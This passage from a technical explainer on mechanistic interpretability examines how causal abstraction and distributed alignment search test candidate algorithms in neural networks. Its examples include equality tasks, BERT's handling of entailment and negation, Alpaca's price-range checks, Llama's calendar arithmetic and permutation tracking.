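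Dropping variables from an algorithm gives a coarser version of it. If the detailed algorithm is true of a network, the coarser one is too, because its predictions are a subset of the detailed algorithm's. If we drop both equalities, only the inputs and the output are left, and the resulting algorithm is true of every network that always answers correctly.

For this task, the implication almost runs the other way too. Suppose that a part u of some layer passes every swap for left equality, and let v be the rest of the layer. Now combine u from an input s with v from an input b. Because u passes, the network outputs whether the left relation in s equals the right relation in b. This is also a run on s with v swapped in from b, and the first algorithm predicts the same output for a swap of right equality. So v passes as the variable for right equality, and the only remaining question is whether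 a smaller part of v would be enough.

This explains an odd result in the 16-neuron network. With eight coordinates for each variable, both equalities reached 1.00, but left equality alone reached only 0.90. The eight coordinates that carried left equality in the first search would have scored almost perfectly in the second, so the 0.90 almost certainly reflects DAS's failure to find a better rotation, not a fact about the network. Geiger and colleagues suggest ranking candidates by IIA to see which describes the network better. This is sensible for rival algorithms, but when a detailed algorithm scores perfectly, a coarser version of it can score lower only because of a flaw in the search or the sample of swaps.

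The first-object candidate is more useful as a contrast. It is trivially true at the input, where w has its own set of numbers, so the experiment tests how far into the network w is still stored in a separate part. The chance-level scores suggest that this separation is already gone by the first hidden layer.

### Stored objects or a stored relation

Without that result, we could conclude much less from the high scores for equality. A first layer that only copied the four objects would pass every swap, like the adding network that kept x, y and z in separate neurons. This is because swapping the copies of w and x together brings in the source's left pair, which later layers can then compare.

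Geiger and colleagues ran a second search to check whether the subspace that carried left equality simply stored the two objects. They kept the learned rotation fixed and trained another rotation inside that subspace to look for a half that carried the first object. If the subspace stored both objects, this search should have been able to separate them, but IIA was between 0.50 and 0.51 in all six settings. They concluded that the network encodes an abstract equality relation and does not merely store the identities of its inputs.

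The second search adds only limited evidence, because the left-equality subspace is part of the layer, and DAS had already searched the whole layer for the first object without success. The narrower search helps mainly if the wider one had got stuck. Both searches failed, so the limits described earlier apply, though the same method did find the equalities in the same layer.

The failed searches are evidence against the network storing the objects themselves, but they don't show that it stores a plain "same" or "different". In Geiger's hand-built network, no part of the first layer holds w by itself, and the network passes every swap for both equalities. Yet its variable for the left pair is an amount, p, that measures how much the two objects differ. The alignment counts zero as "same" and anything above zero as "different", and IIA depends only on the final answer, so it can't distinguish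 an amount from a true-or-false value. Penn and colleagues raised much the same possibility about baboons. The true-or-false algorithm still describes the hand-built network correctly, but it leaves out how large the difference is.

### Untrained networks

A flexible search might find an alignment even in a network that computes nothing useful. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which got hierarchical equality right only half the time. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the size of the hidden layer.

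DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The researchers had expected this, because more random neurons give DAS more random structure to search through. For example, a rotation of 1,600 numbers has about 1.3 million adjustable angles, compared with 120 for a rotation of 16.

They describe the control as showing that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". That is a fair reading for the small networks. The trained networks were also small, with hidden layers the same size as their inputs, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the score of 1.00. For very large hidden layers, the same control is a reason to distrust a high IIA unless an untrained network of the same size scores much lower.

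The control also covers only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more flexible invertible maps. The differences between layers vanished, and untrained networks reached more than 80% IIA.

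## Word entailment and negation in BERT

DAS clearly separated the candidates in the equality network. In the same 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, but there every candidate's best score was above 0.95. A second search led them to conclude that one of the variables they had found was really two input words stored side by side.

### Sentence pairs that differ in one word

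The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built MoNLI, a set of 2,678 such pairs. They took sentences from an existing dataset, SNLI, and replaced one noun in each with a more general or more specific word. Each replacement gives two examples, because either sentence can be the premise.

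"A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", since a taxi is a car. The reverse pair is neutral, because the car may not be a taxi. The word "not" reverses the direction of entailment. If three children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers, but children who are not holding flowers may still be holding some other plant. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain a "not" of this kind.

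A short program gets every example right:

1. Work out whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word, as "taxi" entails "car". Call the result the word relation.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse it.
3. Answer "entails" if the result is true and "neutral" if it is false.

After training only on SNLI, BERT got 94.4% of the plain examples right but 2.2% of the negated ones, roughly what the program would score without step 2. SNLI contains only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, so BERT had little chance to learn that step. After further training on negated examples, it got 90% of new negated examples right, although their substituted words had not appeared in that training. These scores do not show whether BERT works out the word relation as a separate step.

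### Swapping the word relation

Suppose the base is a negated pair with "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis, and the source is a plain pair with "pugs" and "dogs". In the base, the word relation is false because a tree need not be an elm, and "not" reverses it, so the answer is "entails". In the source, the relation is true and nothing reverses it, so the answer is also "entails". Swapping the source's word relation into the base makes the base's relation true. The base's "not" then reverses it, so the program predicts "neutral", which is not the answer to either input.

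For the DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT until it answered every MoNLI test example correctly. Each of BERT's 12 layers represents each token with 768 numbers. They searched only the numbers for the token that marks the start of the input, because the model computes its answer from that token's numbers in the last layer. The ranges below cover three subspace sizes.

| Candidate | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
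|---|---|---|---|
| word relation and negation | 0.65–0.67 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.86–0.92 |
| word relation only | 0.88–0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| identity of one word | 0.88–0.89 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.88–0.93 |

At layer 9, the first candidate, the program with both variables, scored 1.00 when each variable had 256 rotated coordinates. The second candidate is a coarser version of the first, so it also scored 1.00, as expected. But the third candidate, which carries a single word forward and does all the comparing later, scored within a few points of them. From these results alone, we could say little about whether layer 9 had compared the words yet.

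The table also gives scores on the training pairs, but these are weaker evidence here than for the equality network, where the pairs far outnumbered the rotation's adjustable angles. In BERT, a rotation of 768 numbers has about 295,000 such angles, and DAS fitted it to 24,000 pairs for the first candidate and 10,000 for each of the others.

### A relation, or two words to compare later

Suppose layer 9 stores the premise's word in one group of rotated coordinates and the hypothesis's word in another, without comparing them. Swapping both groups together would then bring in the source's two words, and a later layer could compare them, just as it could have compared copied objects in the equality task. So swapping the whole subspace can't show whether it stores the two words or the relation between them.

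Swapping only one of the words can tell them apart. Suppose the base is a plain pair with "mammal" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis, and the source is a plain pair with "pug" and "dog". The answer to both is "entails". If the subspace holds the two words and we swap in only the hypothesis's word, the later layer compares "mammal" with "dog", and the answer becomes "neutral". If the subspace holds only the relation, it has the same value for both inputs, so swapping any part of it leaves the answer at "entails".

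Geiger and colleagues searched for such a part by training a second rotation inside the layer-9 subspace, as they had for equality. This time they found one: half of the subspace matched the predictions for a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" containing two word identities. The score is for only one word (the premise's according to the main text, the hypothesis's according to an appendix), so their claim that the rest of the subspace holds the other word is an inference.

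The program still correctly describes this network at a coarse level. BERT has to combine the two words somewhere before it answers, and the program specifies how the answer depends on them. But if the decomposition is right, the part of layer 9 that passed the test for the comparison does not yet contain its result.

The decomposition has its own weakness, because many single-word swaps don't separate the two readings. Suppose the base still has "mammal" and "animal", but the source has "animal" in the premise and "dog" in the hypothesis. Swapping the hypothesis's word gives "mammal" and "dog", which is neutral. Swapping the relation also gives "neutral", because "animal" does not entail "dog", so a part that carried only the relation would pass this swap too. The paper gives one score over all swaps, so we can't tell how often the two predictions differed.

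"Word identity" may also be too strong a description. To keep the correct answer well defined, the researchers always chose a replacement that was more general or more specific than the word it would be compared with. A network could therefore pass every swap by storing a number for how general each word is and comparing those numbers later.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) uses swaps designed to separate readings like these. It studies negation in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without further training. Each model reads an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and answers true, false or unknown. In the proposed algorithm, the model checks whether the two describe the same event and, if so, whether they have the same polarity (both affirmative or both negative). The second check produces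 a relation between two inputs, much like the word relation in MoNLI.

Doan and colleagues distinguished that relation from its inputs by using sources in which both sentences had changed polarity, from affirmative to negative or the reverse. This change preserves the relation, so swapping in a part that carries the relation should not change the answer, while swapping in a part that carries only the claim's polarity should reverse it. Other swaps tested whether a part simply copied the source's answer. For each variable, they reported the lowest IIA on any of these tests, so that a high average could not hide a failure. The claim's polarity reached 88.1% in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini at the last word of the claim, and the assumption's polarity reached 70.2% and 68.3%. These scores are lower than those for BERT, but they come from tests that a rival variable should fail.

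### What "partially realizes" meant

Before DAS, Geiger and colleagues swapped whole vectors in BERT, and the matches were far from perfect. In the 2020 MoNLI study, they chose one promising location, the hypothesis's word at layer 3, and tried every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million swaps. They looked for groups of examples within which every swap matched the program. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Chance would almost never produce a group larger than 20, but even the largest group contains less than 4% of the dataset.

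Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the same measure on a harder dataset, MQNLI, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Its sentences combine "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with adjectives, adverbs and negation. One example pairs "every silly professor sells not every book" with the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book", and the correct label for their relation is neutral. In the hardest version, the training set contains only the examples that a simple symbolic program would need to solve the rest. BERT scored 88% on the test, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, scored 46%.

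The program that generated the labels is tree-shaped. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between matching phrases, and continues upward until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences. The researchers made a separate simplified version of the tree for each of 13 relations in it, rather than testing the full tree at once. Each version keeps a single relation as its intermediate variable and computes the answer from that relation and the remaining words.

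For example, suppose the base compares "some happy baker" with "no baker" (a contradiction), and the source compares "every happy person" with "some happy baker" (an entailment). The first noun phrase is more specific than the second in the base but more general in the source. Swapping the source's noun-phrase relation into the base makes it like comparing "some person" with "no baker", so the algorithm predicts "neutral". Because there are three possible answers, this prediction can differ from both the base's answer and the source's.

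For each simplified algorithm, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and tried swaps for all one million ordered pairs at dozens of locations. They recorded the largest group in which every swap, in both directions, made the network give the answer the algorithm predicted, provided that the algorithm predicted a changed answer for at least one of those swaps. The largest group overall had 383 examples and was for the relation between the object noun phrases, at layer 4 of BERT. For the other 12 relations, BERT's largest groups had between 55 and 214 examples. The LSTM's largest groups had between 4 and 25.

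These figures are not IIA scores. A group of 383 examples accounts for only about 15% of the million ordered pairs, and many pairs outside it may match too. But requiring only one changed answer is a weak test, since the algorithm could predict no change for most swaps inside a large group.

So "partially realizes" meant only that, for most of the relations in the tree, there was some location in BERT and some sizable group of examples on which a one-variable algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap. The location and the group could differ between relations, so BERT need not have run the whole tree on any single example. Its training had also encouraged it to represent the relations. According to an appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, both networks were trained on labels for the matching phrases as well as for whole sentences. Without the phrase labels, BERT's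 test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

The researchers also tested alternatives to the noun-phrase variable, which depends on four words, by adding one word or removing one or two. None exceeded 383, and the worst reached only 88. But a version that added the premise's subject noun reached 372, too close to 383 to be much evidence against that version.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used the search for matching groups to improve a candidate algorithm. They trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. DAS found a location that seemed to carry the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. They then found a group of inputs on which nearly all swaps matched, and "A and B" was false for most of them. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a part that carries only C looks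 the same as one that carries the whole answer.

The score is consistent with this explanation. If a part carries only C, the network's output after the swap differs from the algorithm's when the source's C is false and "A and B" differs between base and source. This happens on 3/16 of random pairs, which gives an IIA of 0.81, close to the 0.78 they found. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and, using DAS, found a nearly perfect alignment for it. A partial match can therefore mean that the network carries a simpler variable that equals the proposed one on the matching inputs.

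### Interchange intervention training

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a network like BERT, so it is hard to tell whether an intermediate score is due to the network or to the search. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interchange intervention training, which makes a network adopt a chosen algorithm. This method is the reverse of DAS. The researcher fixes an alignment, makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and adjusts the network's weights to move its output toward the algorithm's. If the error reaches zero on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least when we consider its intermediate variables one at a time.

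The smallest example is another AND network. It answered all four inputs correctly but matched the algorithm on only 26 of 32 swaps (16 swaps for each of two variables). After one training step on a single swap, it matched on all 32, and its four answers were unchanged.

They also used the method on MQNLI, training BERT to carry the relation between phrases such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread" at the position of the first sentence's verb. When they chose layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA came close to 100%. For comparison, they trained BERT on extra sentences made by exchanging the same phrases between examples. That network also answered almost perfectly, but its IIA was very low. The two networks therefore differ at the chosen location, though the second may compute the relation somewhere else.

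A network that has learned a chosen algorithm in this way can be used to test other methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists this as one of two ways to obtain networks with known explanations. The other is to compile a program directly into a network's weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks look very different from trained ones, since most of their weights are zero.

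Gupta and colleagues also found that the original training method never swaps the parts of the network that the alignment leaves out, so those parts can still influence the answer even when the aligned parts pass every test. Their stricter version also swaps the unaligned parts and penalizes any change in the output. They used it to build 85 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) from compiled programs, and one more from an algorithm that other researchers had proposed for a language model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a six-layer model trained in the same way, so that researchers can count how many of the true connections a method finds.

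In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a method for deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm, using networks whose algorithms they already knew. The networks' task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta and colleagues' technique to make 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The method compares the networks' internal activations and gives a score near 1 when it can't distinguish two algorithms. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

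## Price ranges in Alpaca and calendar arithmetic in Llama

Researchers had trained BERT and the equality network on the tasks they then studied. In 2023, Wu and colleagues instead tested Alpaca as its developers had released it. Alpaca is a language model with 7 billion parameters, made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. The researchers knew of no earlier attempt to apply causal abstraction to a large general-purpose language model.

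The prompt gives a price range and a price, and Alpaca has to answer "yes" if the price lies within the range and "no" otherwise. All amounts are under 10 dollars. Wu and colleagues left out very narrow and very wide ranges because Alpaca made too many mistakes on them. On the remaining ranges, it was still right only 85% of the time.

They tested four candidate algorithms:

1. Lower bound: check whether the price is above the lower bound, then get the answer from that result, the price and the upper bound.
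2. Both bounds: check the two bounds separately and answer "yes" if the price passes both checks.
3. Midpoint: find the middle of the range, then check whether the price is within half the range's width of it.
4. Range identity: carry the whole range forward as one item and compare the price with it at the end.

All four algorithms give the right answer for every price and range. The lower-bound algorithm is a coarser version of the both-bounds algorithm, so both can accurately describe Alpaca.

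An example from the paper's appendix shows how a swap can separate the candidates. The base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is "no".

| What the part carries | What happens after the swap | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower bound | this becomes true, and 1.50 is below 7.50 | yes |
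| whether the price is below the upper bound | this becomes false | no |
| the midpoint | it becomes 6.00, which is 4.50 away from 1.50 | no |
| the range | 1.50 is outside 3.50 to 8.50 | no |
| the price | 9.50 is outside 2.50 to 7.50 | no |
| the final answer, or nothing relevant | the answer stays the same | no |

The swap gives "yes" only if the swapped part carries the lower-bound check. It can't distinguish the midpoint from the range, because both ranges are 5 dollars wide. That requires ranges of different widths. For example, if the base has a range of 4.00 to 7.00 and a price of 3.00, and the source has a range of 2.00 to 8.00, swapping the midpoint gives "no" but swapping the range gives "yes".

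Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to search seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at every token from the price onward. The table gives each candidate's best score and the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Candidate | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| range identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Random rotations score higher for the midpoint and the range because more of those swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. The two candidates that check bounds beat these baselines by about 0.4, and the other two by only about 0.1.

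The checks were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price. Scores fell over the next few tokens and were high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca works out the checks near the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

The low score for range identity is evidence only that Alpaca doesn't carry a swappable copy of the range forward to the price or later tokens. The range comes before the price in the prompt, and the search didn't cover the tokens that state it, so Alpaca may well store the range as a unit there.

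### Does the alignment carry over to new prompts?

Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the lower-bound check with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, then applied it unchanged to prompts with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the old range and 0.95 on the new one. The alignment for the both-bounds algorithm also still worked when prompts opened with irrelevant sentences ("Koalas start each day with a long nap") and when the answers changed from yes and no to "True" and "False". IIA was 0.83 in both cases.

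On an untrained copy of LLaMA, Boundless DAS reached up to 69% IIA, about what one would get by always giving the most common answer (66%). The search could also find a rotation that made the untrained model favor the words "dog" and "give". But on the new prompts, the untrained model's IIA fell to zero. So transfer to new prompts is good evidence that a search has found something the trained model uses.

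But it doesn't show exactly what the model stores. As in the equality task, the part could hold an amount (here, how far the price is above the lower bound) instead of true or false, and that would transfer just as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score might not identify the only correct abstraction.

### Two ways to find the month

Calendar questions have more than two possible answers, so each swap can tell us more. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, works out which month is six months after August. Number the months from 1 to 12, and let m be the starting month and k the number of months to add. The two candidates are:

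- Wrap-around: compute (m + k) mod 12, the remainder after dividing by 12, in a single step. For August plus six, this gives 2, which is February.
- Base-10: compute the ordinary sum m + k, which is 14, and then convert 14 to February.

Both give the same month for every question, so correct answers can't separate them.

It seemed natural to guess that Llama does calendar arithmetic by wrapping around. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange the months and the days of the week in circles. On a circle of months, adding six is half a turn, and January comes right after December. Small networks trained only on modular addition, which also wraps around, use periodic functions too.

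Engels and colleagues showed that the circle affects the model's answer. At the token for the starting month, they replaced the model's position on the circle with the position for another month and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. But both candidate algorithms would produce this result, because the base-10 algorithm also has to identify the month in the question, and it could read the month from the circle before converting it to a number.

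Llama's mistakes seem to fit base-10 addition better than arithmetic on a circle, where four months after November should be no harder to work out than four months after January. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama about every starting month with offsets from 1 to 24. Llama got every question right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55% right when the answer wrapped past December.

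Part of that gap comes from large offsets, which always wrap. For offsets up to 12, the paper's figures imply about 67% accuracy on questions that wrap, still well below 100%. The gap also depends on how the questions are worded and scored. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the same model differently worded questions with offsets up to 12, and counted only the twelve months as possible answers. The model got 95% right, so even if every mistake was on a question that wrapped, its accuracy on those questions was about 91%. The errors are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses.

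### Finding where the addition happens

Feucht and colleagues studied four tasks: months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums such as "6+8=". They used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting point, the offset and the answer.

Suppose the base is "one month after July" and the source is "three months after January". Swapping the starting month gives one month after January, which is February. Swapping the offset gives three months after July, which is October. Swapping the answer gives April. The wrap-around and base-10 algorithms agree on all three, so these swaps can show where the model combines its inputs but not which of the two algorithms it uses to combine them.

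The change happens at layer 18 of 32, in the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. The table gives IIA on test pairs just before and after the change. Each variable took up between 8 and 16 of 4,096 dimensions.

| Task | Starting point (before) | Offset (before) | Answer (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
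| ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points. The MLP seems to take in the month and the offset and output their combination. Ordinary sums show the same pattern less clearly, because DAS could only partly separate the two numbers before the MLP.

### A swap between calendar questions and sums

To separate the candidates, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between tasks. They wrote the base-10 account as one algorithm for all four tasks. It turns the starting point into a number, adds the offset, takes the remainder after dividing by the cycle length (7, 12 or 24), and turns the result back into a day, month or hour. Ordinary sums skip the remainder. Under this account, if the source is a months question and the base is an ordinary sum, replacing the base's addition result with the source's should make the model output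 the months total without taking the remainder.

| Source | Correct answer | Prediction if the part carries the wrapped result | Prediction if it carries the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| two months after January | March | 3 | 3 |
| three months after December | March | 3 | 15 |
| six months after August | February | 2 | 14 |

The two questions about March make the best test. A part that carried only "March" should have the same effect on an addition prompt whichever question it came from, even if the model can't use a wrapped month as a number there.

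Swaps from month questions into sums at layer 18 produced the predicted total more than 60% of the time. This figure includes outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that calendar questions don't require Llama to represent the hundreds digit, because their sums are always small. Sources with the same month but different totals led to different numbers, and the swaps never made a month more likely.

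Some swaps came from questions that Llama gets wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63% of these swaps, the output was the correct sum (30 for the October question). On such questions, the model often seems to add correctly and then fail to convert the sum to a month.

Swaps in the other direction test whether the calendar questions use the sum. With "6+8=" as the source and any months question as the base, the base-10 algorithm predicts "February". Such predictions were correct at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. For months, they were correct about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without a swap.

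These results are stronger evidence than a high IIA within one task. DAS learned each subspace from swaps within a single task, for which the two candidates make the same predictions, so it could not have fitted the subspace to the predictions that separate them. Because the output could be any number or month, a useless alignment would rarely have produced the right one.

The evidence from weekdays is weaker. Swaps from weekday questions into sums gave totals consistently 4 too high if Monday counts as 1. Feucht and colleagues therefore counted Monday as 5, but they chose this numbering after seeing the results. In a separate experiment, the best numbering had Saturday as 0. The two numberings might be compatible, because counting Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, which has the same last digit as 0. The researchers admit this is "messy" and that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days.

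### What "base-10" means here

"Base-10 addition" suggests adding digits in columns and carrying, but Feucht and colleagues propose something different. They think Llama represents a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

which depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T. The periods they found were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, the model would find that the sum is even, that it leaves 4 when divided by 5, and that it leaves 4 when divided by 10. It can do all of this in parallel, with no carrying. On the larger circles neighboring numbers lie close together, and the smaller ones help to tell them apart.

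Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in ordinary sums, and the same probes found them in calendar questions. They then tested whether the model uses the circles by moving its activations to the position of a chosen sum. If they chose 6, for example, the answer to any months question should become June. This worked on average but failed for some questions, and they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where some of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

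The weekday experiment also leaves part of the computation unexplained. The researchers moved the activations only on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which together determine only the last digit of a sum. Three days after Wednesday gives 3 + 3 = 6, a Saturday, and nine days after Sunday gives 7 + 9 = 16, a Tuesday. Both sums end in 6, so Llama must use some other information to tell them apart.

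Individual neurons provide further evidence. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the MLP at layer 18 whose output feeds mainly into the subspace that DAS had found for the answers to ordinary sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the total. Each responds periodically to the sum, with one of the six periods, and adds to the circle with the same period. The table shows the effects of setting these neurons to zero, and of setting all the others in that MLP to zero instead. The calendar figures are for offsets within one cycle.

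| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | Without the others | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| ordinary sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just those two to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbors, as expected if they help distinguish 14 from 13 and 15.

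### Would another algorithm pass the same swaps?

The cross-task swaps count heavily against the idea that layer 18 holds only the wrapped month, but several other possibilities remain.

Llama could add digit by digit. A part that represented the sum as a tens digit and a units digit would pass every cross-task swap, because those swaps replace the whole sum however the model computed it. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and changing these circles often changed the number as intended. Digits are hard to distinguish from parallel remainders, because the circle for the units digit is the circle with period 10, and numbers with the same tens digit lie close together on a circle with period 100. The evidence for parallel remainders here comes from the neurons,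 not the swaps.

The model could also store the wrapped month with the number of full cycles, so that 14 becomes "February, one cycle on". This has the same information as 14, so it could also distinguish the two routes to March. But a shared format for numbers is much more likely, because otherwise later layers would have to turn a month and a cycle count back into 14 while working on a sum unrelated to months.

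We also don't know how Llama gets from 14 to February. It might compute a remainder, or it might have learned a separate answer for each total. Both explanations fit the results of all the swaps. Llama's accuracy on months falls from 100% for totals up to 12 to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. This looks more like separately learned answers, with those for larger totals learned less well, than a general method for computing remainders. Feucht and colleagues leave this step for future work.

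Finally, Llama could have a wrap-around method alongside the base-10 one. Without the 28 neurons, it still answers 37% of months questions correctly, more than four times the chance rate. Other neurons may do some of the same addition, or the model may have a second method. Feucht and colleagues looked for a circle of answers at the last token and could not reliably detect one before layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. But they searched only the five main directions in which the activations vary, so they would have missed a circle outside those directions.

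*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that Llama calculates by moving smoothly around a circle. When the researchers gradually moved the activation for a weekday around the circle at an early layer, the model's behavior changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They conclude that the circle is really seven separate states. This doesn't rule out the wrap-around algorithm, which needs only seven positions and a rule for getting from one to another.

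### Models that mix several algorithms

Llama might also use different methods for different questions, which would be consistent with a success rate of 60%. Two studies from 2025 found such mixtures.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, perfectly. They then used DAS to search each layer for the separate numbers, the three possible partial sums and the total. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y fitted better than y + z or x + z, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can use x but not z when it reaches y.

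But none of the partial sums fitted completely. Only the total did, and it passed at every layer, even before the model had added anything. The subspace was large enough to carry over everything about the source that affected the answer, so this candidate was almost certain to pass. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They proposed combined algorithms that compute different variables depending on the input.

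Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a mixture in nine language models used without further training, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The models read a list of who loves what and answer a question about it. Suppose the base list is Ann and ale, Joe and jam, Pete and pie, Tim and tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list is Joe and ale, Ann and pie, Pete and jam, Tim and tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Swapping the activation at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer, separates three candidates:

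- If it carries a position in the list, the source supplies "second", and the second item in the base list is jam.
- If it carries the name in the question, the source supplies "Ann", who loves ale in the base list.
- If it carries a pointer to the answer word itself, the source supplies "pie", which also appears in the base list.

A swap with no effect would leave the answer as tea, so all four outcomes differ.

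With twenty pairs in the list, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms and fitted their weights to the model's responses after swaps. On held-out combinations of positions, the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm that used only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every item as equally likely. Earlier studies had found strong evidence for position alone, but they used lists of only two or three pairs, which have almost no middle.

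## Two ways of tracking shuffled objects in language models

A single language model can mix several algorithms, but similar models can also learn different ones. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to give the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. The models were accurate on sequences about as long as those in training. Swapping activations showed that they fell into two groups with distinct internal patterns, and the two groups made different kinds of errors on longer sequences.

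### Shuffling three objects

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Three objects, A, B and C, have six possible orders, so there are six permutations, including the one that leaves everything in place. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order can affect the result. If we start from ABC and exchange the first two objects, then the last two, we get BAC and then BCA. If we exchange the last two first, we get ACB and then CAB.

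Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time. Its parity is even if this takes an even number of swaps and odd otherwise. ABC, BCA and CAB are even rearrangements of ABC, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. A sequence of actions has odd parity if it contains an odd number of odd actions, whatever their order. Knowing the parity rules out three of the six possible answers.

Li and colleagues' models read a sequence of permutations, called actions, and predict the order of the objects after each one. The task has two versions, one with three objects and one with five. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Many other problems that involve a changing situation, such as working out the value of a logical expression, can be converted into the five-object version.

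### Four candidate algorithms

Although the order of the actions matters, the grouping doesn't, just as it doesn't in addition. We can combine the first two actions into one permutation, combine the next two into another, and then compose the results. This leaves room for several algorithms:

1. Step by step: start with the first action and add one more at each layer.
2. All at once: compute the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is.
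3. Tree: combine neighboring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, then fours into eights, and so on.
4. Parity first: compute the parity in a few early layers, and work out the rest of the answer with a tree.

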